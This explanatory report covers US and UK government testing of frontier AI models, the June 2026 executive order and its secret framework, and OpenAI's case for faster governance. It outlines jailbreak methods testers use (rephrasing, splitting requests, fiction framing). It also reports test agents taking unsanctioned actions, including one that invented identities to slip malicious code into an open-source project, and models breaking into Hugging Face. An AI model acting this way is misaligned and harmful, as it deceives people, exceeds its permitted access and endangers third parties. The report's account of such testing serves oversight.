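# How AI developers have responded to government testing of frontier models

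## Who tests frontier AI models for governments

Government agencies test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They look for abilities that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon, and for weaknesses in the safeguards meant to prevent such use. The agencies depend on the cooperation of frontier developers, the companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, does the testing. Its main foreign counterpart is the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

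In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework under which developers let the government test their most capable models before release. OpenAI had welcomed the idea before the order, and by September it was asking Congress for mandatory rules. Government testing was already underway by then. UK AISI has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, and its US counterpart signed its first agreements with developers in August 2024.

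### Capability tests and safeguard tests

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards before its developer releases it. To test a cyber capability, for example, evaluators might connect the model to a computer on a closed practice network, tell it to reach a protected file on another machine, and record how many of the necessary steps it completes without human help. They run the exercise many times because a model that fails on one attempt may succeed on the next. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) published cyber evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 13 April 2026 and reported continued improvement.

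When a developer releases a model in stages, it is less clear what counts as testing before release. CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) by 27 July. Customers could already use Kimi K3 but could not yet download it and run it outside Moonshot's control. A developer cannot take a model back after publishing its weights, so a test before then can still matter a good deal.

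A safeguard test checks whether evaluators can get a model to help with something it should refuse. Safeguards include training that makes the model refuse certain requests, and classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Evaluators leave these safeguards in place and ask for something such as the steps for making a nerve agent. When the model refuses, they try to get round the refusal by rephrasing the request, splitting it into innocent-looking questions, or passing it off as fiction. A technique that works is called a jailbreak. Almost any safeguard can be bypassed eventually, so the useful measurement is how much skill and time the evaluators needed to find a jailbreak.

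This second kind of work appeals to developers because it finds faults they can fix. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of it. The UK AI Security Institute said that the two companies had given its evaluators non-public tools and details of how their safeguards worked, and that the purpose was partly to help developers strengthen their systems. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI said its work with the American testers had produced insights into two novel vulnerabilities. The company has since extended the collaboration to its AI agents, models that can use software and take a series of actions without step-by-step instructions.

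Capability tests often need a different version of the model from the one the public will get. A model that refuses to write attack code scores the same as one that cannot write it, so testing with safeguards on would partly measure refusals. Developers therefore "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's announcement of 5 May 2026, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The underlying ability matters even if the public version is well defended, because someone may find a jailbreak after release or steal the weights, or the developer may relax the safeguards for selected customers. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it launched on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only.

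Such testing carries its own risks. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, UK AISI ran 122 tests of agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with internet access allowed and the developers' cyber classifiers disabled. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 agents and two by GPT-5.6 Sol agents. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented online identities and tried to persuade a maintainer to approve the code. The attempt failed, and UK AISI identified no real-world harm from any of the runs. The figures do not apply to ordinary customers, who use the models with the classifiers enabled. They also cannot be used to compare the two models without knowing how many runs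 each had.

Outside evaluators also work under very different conditions from one model to the next. Some get no access before release, some get less than a week, and some get more than twenty working days. They may or may not see the developer's own test results or learn what the training data contained. More access improves testing, but it also creates more places where a model could be stolen and more chances for competitors to learn about it. The reliability of a finding that a model lacks some dangerous ability therefore depends on which version the testers had and how long they had it.

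### CAISI

CAISI began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department set it up after President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science and technical standards. On 29 August 2024, the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, the first of their kind between the US government and the industry. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that set up a framework for the institute to access major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would work with the companies on how to evaluate and reduce risks, and would suggest safety improvements to them in close collaboration with its British counterpart. NIST did not announce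 a minimum testing period or any power to delay a release.

Within four months, the two governments were testing together. An account by the UK AI Security Institute, dated 18 December 2024, describes how it and the American institute jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 model before deployment.

The Trump administration kept the AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change on 3 June 2025 and presented it as a break with the past. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security and said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." Reporters disagreed about how much had changed. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move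 to Rebrand* described a sharp departure from Biden-era policy, while FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the office's primary role as "more or less the same".

For developers, the tasks Lutnick gave the office mostly support FedScoop's account. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with companies, evaluate their models and help industry write voluntary standards. But its focus shifted toward national security. The institute's 2024 announcement had referred to safety across a range of risk areas. CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", for which the department gave the examples of cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to assess the AI systems of America's adversaries, including for hidden backdoors. Lutnick also told it to represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology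 by foreign governments, a slightly odd task for an office that also tests American developers' models.

Some of the models CAISI tests come from companies that have not signed agreements with it. For example, it has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 with open weights that anyone can download and test. American developers generally keep the weights of their most capable models private, so CAISI needs the company's agreement to test those models, especially before release.

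By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with five American companies. On 5 May it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, covering evaluations before and after release and joint research. It had also renegotiated its partnerships from 2024 to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI* identified these as the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Experts from other parts of government may take part in the evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, whereas in his 2025 list Lutnick had asked CAISI to lead only unclassified evaluations.

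In the same announcement, NIST said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that developers had not yet released. These may not all have been tests before release, because the preceding sentence also covers assessment after deployment and other research, and NIST did not break the number down or name the models. The total is good evidence that the office had a working routine with developers before the June order, but it doesn't show how often CAISI saw a model early enough to influence its release.

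In autumn 2026 the office took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* reported that in late September Trump had ordered agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their official language. The order defines the new term as the same technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, whereas researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities. The tasks on the office's new official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, match those of 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". None of them lets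 the office permit or forbid a release. The office runs on $10 million a year and had no permanent director as of 8 November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests models in domains that its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes as critical to national security and public safety. No British law obliges developers to submit models, so access depends on agreements that differ by company. The British government has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, and the institute says that all of them include commitments to work with it. The institute also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that covers shared data and joint publications. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards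 (US) and Innovation* describes partnerships with both the British and the American testers. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that the institute already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment. He did not rule out putting the testing on a statutory footing.

Two months later, Anthropic reportedly declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI before its launch, although it gave access to similar American organisations, according to a Financial Times story cited in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Anthropic did not answer IT Pro's request for an explanation. The British government replied that cooperation with the company continued and that UK AISI had tested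 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the week before. On 25 September, however, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. These are press reports and do not establish the companies' reasons, but they are consistent with the terms of access, under which a developer can change its mind about a test without breaking the law.

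### Main events of 2026

- **April:** Anthropic releases Claude Mythos Preview to a restricted group of organisations.
- **5 May:** CAISI announces its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- **June:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409; the government also, as IT Pro reported, temporarily bars foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.
- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses, in eWeek's account, that its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation.
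- **By 1 August:** The government finishes the framework that carries out the June order's testing provisions, but does not publish it.
- **September:** OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory rules.
- **29 September:** Leading developers sign voluntary commitments at the White House on internal evaluations, outside audits and board oversight.
- **30 November:** New calls for legislation on frontier models.

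## The White House order of June 2026 and its testing framework

Executive Order 14409 is mostly about defending computer networks. It directs agencies to protect federal systems, look for flaws in software and hire security specialists. One section sets up voluntary testing of frontier models. Accounts of the signing date differ by a day, but the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is dated 2 June.

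Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross led the effort, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI CEO to Share Oversight Ideas in Wake of Trump AI Order* (2026). They nearly had an order in May, but Trump called off the signing. He said he didn't want the federal government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The signed order allows the government 30 days with a model, down from 90 in the May draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The cut fits Trump's objection, though other changes may also have helped win him over.

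### How the scheme works

The order gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified test and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The test is a benchmark, a set of tasks scored in a fixed way, that measures "advanced cyber capabilities". The testing section does not mention biological and chemical weapons, which CAISI also tests for.

A model that reaches the benchmark's threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not define further. The order gives the decision to the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence agency. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that this puts an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, in charge of the final determination. Read literally, however, the order has the director set the threshold and does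 not say who applies it to a particular model. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, takes the order to mean that the director also designates the models, which is probably how it works in practice.

| Body | Part in the testing scheme |
| --- | --- |
| Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Build the classified benchmark and design the voluntary framework |
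| Director of the NSA | Makes the determination about covered frontier models |
| National Cyber Director and the president's science and technology assistant | Advise on the benchmark, the framework and the determination |
| Director of CISA | Advises the NSA director on the determination |
| Commerce Department, through the director of NIST | Advises on the benchmark and the framework |

The order does not name CAISI. The office can contribute through NIST, but the order gives it no job of its own.

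While a model is still under development, its developer can enter the scheme by asking the government whether the model counts as covered. If it does, the developer may give the government access to it. The order calls for this access to come with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and precautions against insiders leaking or stealing the model. It does not specify whether the government receives the weights or only a connection to the developer's servers, or whether the developer should switch off its safeguards for the test.

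The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". Many press accounts describe this as 30 days before public release, but Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) distinguishes release to partners from release to the public. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still meet the order's terms. The order does not specify when the period ends if a developer releases a model to the public without giving it to partners first.

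The trusted partners are organisations that get a covered model early to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic had already released Claude Mythos Preview this way in April, choosing the partners itself. Under the order, the developer and the government select the partners together to protect critical infrastructure. An earlier section of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might receive covered models "where appropriate".

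Under the final clause of the testing section, nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. A developer can therefore ignore the scheme without breaching the order. But the clause covers only that section, and the order elsewhere preserves any authority agencies hold under other laws, which matters for the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic.

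The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. If a review runs late, the developer can release the model anyway, but it cannot use the order to make the agencies hurry or explain themselves. The order provides for officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it does not specify what the government or the developer should do if a model tests badly.

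### What is known about the August framework

The order is public, but the framework for carrying it out is not. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave feedback on a draft, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's Altman returns to DC ahead of crucial deadline*. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that, days before the deadline, outsiders still did not know how the review would run, what would count as a frontier model or whether taking part would really be voluntary.

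The administration met its deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed the framework was final and would be discussed with industry on Tuesday 4 August, but gave no details of its contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen the document or when companies would start using it. The White House said it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic.

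The most reliable information about the document comes from a lawsuit. On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four parts of the executive branch under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group complained that the administration had not disclosed the framework's contents, its legal basis or which companies were involved. The group later narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the text of the framework and the documents identifying trusted partners.

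The government answered on 30 October and withheld everything. It had to list the records, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list, which covers 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another is a 24 May draft of the executive order, which includes a discussion of legal authority with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The government identified this draft as its record of the legal basis for the framework.

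The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, identifying the trusted partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model. The first is dated 25 June and the last 17 September, so the partner stage was already running about five weeks before the government finished the framework. The government says it derived the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. Developers therefore seem to submit names for the government to clear. That gives officials more control than the order's word "collaborate" suggests, although the index does not show whether they ever rejected anyone.

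Other claims about the framework rest on unnamed sources or outsiders' descriptions. Politico's sources said that the vetting would cover only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper AI software, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. Protect Democracy says the framework covers certain models whose developers do not release their code. Both accounts suggest that it covers a small group of closed American models, but nobody outside the process can check them against the text. In late July, The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly building Astra* described a process that "requires official approval before public release". That would seem to conflict with the order's statement that it does not create a licence requirement, and it may be a loose description of a voluntary review.

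### The argument over publication

The framework was still secret when Bot Mutiny reported on the lawsuit on 6 November. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* separately reported that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, had asked weeks earlier for the framework to be published. It and Americans for Responsible Innovation led a letter to Trump on 9 September that 28 organisations signed. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, to Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group that usually opposes regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the government may have good reasons to withhold some portions,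 but asks for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

The letter's main argument is about accountability. Its signatories believe that the government's priority access to a very powerful technology gives it the power to deny or restrict everyone else's access. The order grants no such power. But without seeing the framework, the public cannot tell whether officials are using their early access to press for delays. That is a better reason to publish the framework than the letter's flat assertion that the power exists.

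The signatories also worry that a framework only the largest companies have read could help those companies keep their lead and let them shape the rules they will have to follow. Another concern is that Congress is considering legislation on frontier models without seeing how the executive branch already reviews them. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

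The administration has given its reasons for withholding the records mainly in the lawsuit. In its letter of 30 October, it claims that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". For the framework itself, it also relies on a 2015 law that protects shared cybersecurity information, and on the confidentiality of presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice. It adds that the messages about trusted partners contain confidential commercial information. The White House did not respond when CBS News asked about the framework in September.

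Some of the secrecy seems reasonable. Semafor's columnist Reed, who does not much object to it, argues that the reviews give the government early knowledge of what new models can do in both attack and defence, and that it would want to keep such knowledge private anyway. Publishing the benchmark tasks might also let a developer train a model to score well on them, or to score badly to avoid designation. Customer lists are commercially sensitive.

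However, these reasons apply to test questions, results and names, and much less to the terms on which a company takes part. How to apply, how long a review lasts and who sees the model are ordinary administrative matters, and the White House has already gone over the framework with selected companies. But the government says it could not release any part of the 60 pages separately. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on that claim.

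### Developers who were not briefed

Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that the administration generally left smaller companies and developers of open-source models out of its conversations. A company in that position has to decide, without having read the rules, whether to approach the government about a new model.

A company cannot test for itself whether its model meets the benchmark, because the benchmark is classified. Cooley contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for sorting AI systems by risk are public, so a company can read them and form a view. Under the American scheme, the company would have to ask officials, telling them about an unreleased product without knowing how long they would take to answer or what they would want next. A 30-day wait may also cost a small company more than it costs OpenAI,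 which has other products to sell in the meantime.

The company could instead release the model and say nothing, which the order allows. If the model is well below the frontier, this is almost certainly the sensible course. Near the frontier it is riskier, because the company might learn afterwards that officials regarded its model as covered, and it would have given up the chance to place the model early with banks and utilities under a government-backed arrangement. Customers might come to prefer models that the government has reviewed, but they would have trouble identifying them because, CBS News reports, neither the administration nor the companies have to publish results or even say whether a review took place.

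The choice is harder for developers who publish their weights, since they cannot withdraw a model if officials object later. They may be exempt, if the reports about the framework's scope are right. Mark MacCarthy opposes an exemption in an August article titled "US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models", which a court filing by Protect Democracy (2026) cites. An exemption would spare these developers the delay but also exclude them from the trusted-partner stage, and they cannot plan for either outcome until they can read the framework.

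Some companies that only build products with AI also want the text. Arthur Rothrock runs Legion LegalTech, which makes litigation software for lawyers. He supported the lawsuit in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (Rothrock, 2026), though he was not a party to it and took no payment.

### The review of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the first model whose developer has acknowledged a review under the finished framework. Chief executive Sam Altman confirmed the review to Axios in early September at a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina, where Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also interviewed him on stage. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman calls the review a "productive process" and notes that it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it."

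The "of course" is understandable, because Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "critical" on its own cyber risk scale, a level that the company says calls for stronger safeguards during development and before release. Skipping a government review of the cyber capabilities of a model with that rating would have been awkward. Altman also said that working closely with the safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models improve.

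Two months earlier, in July, before the framework was finished, Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" to GPT-5.6 during discussions with the administration. According to Mint's *Sam Altman reveals OpenAI modified ChatGPT-5.6 after US government testing*, he said that the testers would find something, and OpenAI would either agree to fix it or reply that it considered the behaviour good. He said that the government's technical ability had impressed him, also called that review "very productive", and expected the next to go more smoothly because this had been the company's first.

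The July account is more useful because it describes a negotiation in which OpenAI sometimes disagreed with the testers. But as Smillie (2026) pointed out in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*, Altman did not say what the changes were. He told Axios even less about Astra, leaving out how many days the government had the model, what the testers found and whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. He also has an interest in presenting the reviews as rigorous and painless, since he wants customers to trust the models and officials to allow their release quickly.

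## The argument that governance must catch up with innovation

In *Keeping America out in front on AI*, an issue of its newsletter The Prompt, OpenAI welcomed the administration's expected action, the August framework, as a potentially important step toward "closing the gap between innovation and governance". The issue is undated, but it mentions the order Trump signed on 2 June and says the action was expected "this week". The framework was due by Saturday 1 August, so the issue probably went out between 27 and 31 July 2026, about eight weeks after the order.

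The company makes its case in pieces, between remarks about state laws and teachers. In order, the steps are:

1. AI capabilities are advancing quickly, and the pace is increasing.
2. Public institutions are adapting more slowly.
3. The resulting gap endangers Americans and weakens America's lead, above all over China.
4. A national process for evaluating the most advanced models, with defined criteria and timelines, would narrow the gap.
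5. Quick review also improves security directly, because the people who defend computer networks need the best models.
6. The United States should therefore build such a process, with CAISI in a central role, and Congress should follow it with national standards.

### The speed of AI and the speed of law

As evidence of rapid progress, OpenAI cites results on ten mathematics problems that had seen no significant progress for at least ten years. It had given a more general measure in March 2025, in its response to a government request for ideas on AI policy. The time computers took to beat humans at a new benchmark had fallen from about 20 years to five, and then to one or two. Some of the drop may come from the choice of benchmarks, if researchers now design tests that current models nearly pass. Solving a mathematics problem is also very different from breaking into a bank. But the general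 claim is hard to dispute. According to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, models went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

In the same essay, Amodei compares political institutions with Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. Congress has been similarly slow on AI. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that a bipartisan Senate group recommended in 2024 that the country spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards for it, with little follow-up. But Congress can act fast when enough of its members are frightened. The article notes that Congress and the White House moved quickly in the financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic, and it quotes Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and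 former technology executive, as saying, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

The worry about slow institutions is much older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a government can easily change a technology's course but doesn't know enough about its effects to choose well. By the time the effects are plain, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, since some will be wrong.

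Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert gave the worry its current name, "the pacing problem", in a book they edited in 2011. Marchant, a law professor, argued that lawmakers write rules as if technology stood still, and that legislatures, agencies and courts are getting slower at revising them. Faster lawmaking would ease Marchant's problem but do much less for Collingridge's, because a government that acts sooner knows less when it acts.

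Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, restates the dilemma for AI. Premature regulation could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress, while moving too slowly could mean tolerating high levels of risk. He thinks a mature understanding of the risks could easily take decades to develop. He therefore recommends that companies adopt rough safety commitments early and revise them often, much as they release software, and that policymakers encourage the revision. A testing programme fits this advice better than a detailed statute because each test adds to what officials know, and they can replace a test more easily than a law if it turns out to be bad.

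Some legal scholars deny that law simply trails technology. Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian law professor, has argued that describing the two as in a race obscures several different problems. A new technology may need a new rule, or it may be unclear how an old rule applies to it. The old rule may also cover too much or too little, or have lost its purpose. Meg Leta Jones has objected that law helps determine which technologies people build.

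OpenAI has itself used an example of a law that covered too much. In its economic blueprint of January 2025, OpenAI (2025) blamed Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 for stunting the early car industry. The act required someone to walk ahead of every car with a flag, and it limited cars to four miles an hour. But Parliament had passed it for steam-powered road engines, some twenty years before the first petrol cars, and it didn't suit them. A year and a half after the blueprint, OpenAI was worrying about governance that arrives too late. Worrying about either early or late rules can be reasonable, as Collingridge's dilemma implies, but governing faster only helps with late ones.

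Governance of frontier models also looks less slow when it includes more than Congress. The newsletter credits California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts with moving toward a common approach to frontier safety. In June, the federal government temporarily barred foreign users from two Anthropic models without a new statute. The United States does lack a public national rule written for these models, but that is a narrower claim than OpenAI's and easier to defend.

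### What the gap is measured in

OpenAI doesn't specify what kind of gap it means, and different kinds call for different remedies. If the gap is the time between a new capability and a rule about it, Congress can narrow it by legislating faster. If the gap is in what officials know about the models, testing will help. If it is in what officials can require a developer to do, they need legal powers. Developers also worry about a gap between what a model can do and what they can do to keep it safe, which a legislature can't close just by passing a law.

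Time is the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose that capability, measured as the length of task a model can complete based on how long the task takes a skilled person, doubles every four months, and that officials take 18 months to write a rule. Capability then doubles 4.5 times during drafting, which is about a 23-fold increase (2^4.5). If the best model could complete one-hour tasks when drafting began, the best model when the rule is ready can complete 23-hour tasks.

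If a rule takes *T* months to write and capability doubles every *d* months, capability grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) in the meantime.

| Time to write the rule | Doubling time | Growth in capability while officials write |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 months | 4 months | about 23 times |
| 6 months | 4 months | about 2.8 times |
| 18 months | 8 months | about 4.8 times |
| 18 months | 12 months | about 2.8 times |

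On this measure, only the ratio between the time taken to write the rule and the doubling time matters. Officials who write the rule in six months instead of 18 have the same effect as developers who lengthen the doubling time from four months to 12.

A 30-day review has a much smaller effect. If every model waits a month, then after 18 months the public is using models that have improved by a factor of about 19 instead of 23. The 90 days in the May draft of the order would have reduced that to about 13. Either wait delays public access by a fixed amount, but capability still doubles every four months. And if the developer keeps training its next model during the review, as the order allows, the review doesn't change how capable the best model inside the company is.

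The review lets officials learn what a model can do before outside users get it, gives the developer time to repair faults the testers find, and helps agencies prepare for new kinds of attack. These gains are worthwhile, but they would be much the same if capability doubled every four years.

The example exaggerates the problem of slow rules in one respect, because a rule can still apply after models improve. A rule that requires strong safeguards on any model that can carry out a certain kind of attack applies equally to a model that is 23 times as capable. A rule that lists particular models or relies on one fixed test would become outdated much faster. Also, a model that can do a 23-hour task isn't necessarily 23 times as dangerous as one that can do a one-hour task.

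### Whether testing counts as governance

OpenAI asked for defined criteria and timelines after an uncomfortable month for developers. In June, Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, complained in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody knew what a company had to do before the government would accept the broad release of a very capable model, and he thought the administration didn't know either. He reasoned that officials without a standard would keep saying no because they would have nothing to assure them that a model is safe.

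Published criteria would deal with Ball's complaint. The August framework may contain some, but the government has kept the text secret, so only companies that have seen it can get the clarity OpenAI wanted. The secrecy is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in the newsletter that a democracy needs a framework that "incorporates democratic input" into how it reviews and deploys AI. OpenAI doesn't explain what the input would consist of. So far OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have commented on a draft that voters haven't seen.

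Criteria don't settle what happens when a model does badly. In the newsletter, OpenAI says the companies that build the most advanced models shouldn't be the only ones to govern them. But its blueprint for a federal law, published just after the June order, would make it CAISI's job to evaluate models and recommend mitigations, "not to approve or block deployments". In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the blogger thezvi reproduces a comment that the blueprint doesn't make clear what should happen if the tests suggest a model is too dangerous to deploy. The blueprint does call for "meaningful accountability mechanisms" when companies fail to meet safety obligations.

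Advice can still have an effect. OpenAI says it made many changes to GPT-5.6 during its talks with the government, and a company that released a model against a written warning would be under pressure to justify its decision if someone then used the model in an attack. But this pressure is strongest when outsiders know about the warning, and they may never hear of it. Testing that leads only to advice mostly gives officials more information, without adding to their powers.

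*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, goes further and proposes that developers agree to pause when evaluations find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. It cites a small survey of 51 experts, in which 98% agreed that companies trying to build human-level AI should test for dangerous capabilities and 93% thought that these companies should pause development if the tests found any.

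A review before release can also come too late. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during one of the company's own cyber evaluations, when no release was involved. If models can do harm while their developer is still testing them or using them for research, a review tied to the release date misses some of the risk, however clear its criteria are.

### Why defenders want models quickly

OpenAI makes a stronger argument when it says that quick review helps security. Attackers and defenders search for the same flaws in software, and once a defender repairs a flaw, no attacker can use it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. A slow review would use up some of that period.

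This is a reason to get models to defenders quickly, but not necessarily to everyone. OpenAI acknowledges that capabilities that help defenders can also help attackers. The June order's partner stage separates defenders from everyone else, but it comes after the 30-day review, so each day of review can delay access for a bank or a power company. Giving a few defenders access at the start of the review would fit OpenAI's argument better, though it would also give more people access to an unreviewed model.

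Long-standing security problems, rather than a lack of access to new models, may be holding defenders back. OpenAI's own list of cybersecurity problems that have persisted for decades includes insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. A rural hospital that takes six months to install a software update gains little from getting a new model three weeks sooner.

### The appeal to competition with China

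The newsletter contrasts America's "patchwork" of state rules with China's national strategy and standards. Taken at face value, the comparison favours regulation, since it suggests a country can have national AI standards and still compete. OpenAI uses it to argue that American companies should face one set of rules. That may be right, but the complaint is about too many rules from too many places, which has little to do with governance being late. The newsletter also weakens the complaint a few paragraphs later by praising the states for converging.

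The weakest part of the argument is the claim that slow governance leads to lost leadership. A developer with no rules to follow can usually move faster than one that has them, at least for a while. OpenAI's best answer is that democracies are starting to discuss common AI standards, and that the United States will have more influence over those standards if it has a working system at home. An unpredictable review could also hurt American companies more than a predictable one would. Both points support a good process over a bad one, but they don't show that America loses ground to China by having no process.

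A 30-day review would reduce the American lead over China only slightly. Amodei has written that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is otherwise hostile to him. A month is between a twelfth and a sixth of that lead, and research continues while the release of a finished model is delayed. Competition with China is a fair reason to insist that reviews end on time, as OpenAI does, but not to object to a month-long review.

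### Slowing development instead

In the newsletter, OpenAI asks governments to move faster. Slowing AI development would also narrow the gap between governance and innovation, and in the same week more than a thousand people who work for frontier developers asked for the means to slow it.

Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July. It had more than 1,100 signatories that day, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, and later reached 1,386. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They are concerned about automated AI research, in which AI models do more and more of the work of building better models. They think this could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages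 any company or country from slowing down alone. They want the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed for a deliberate, industry-wide slowdown.

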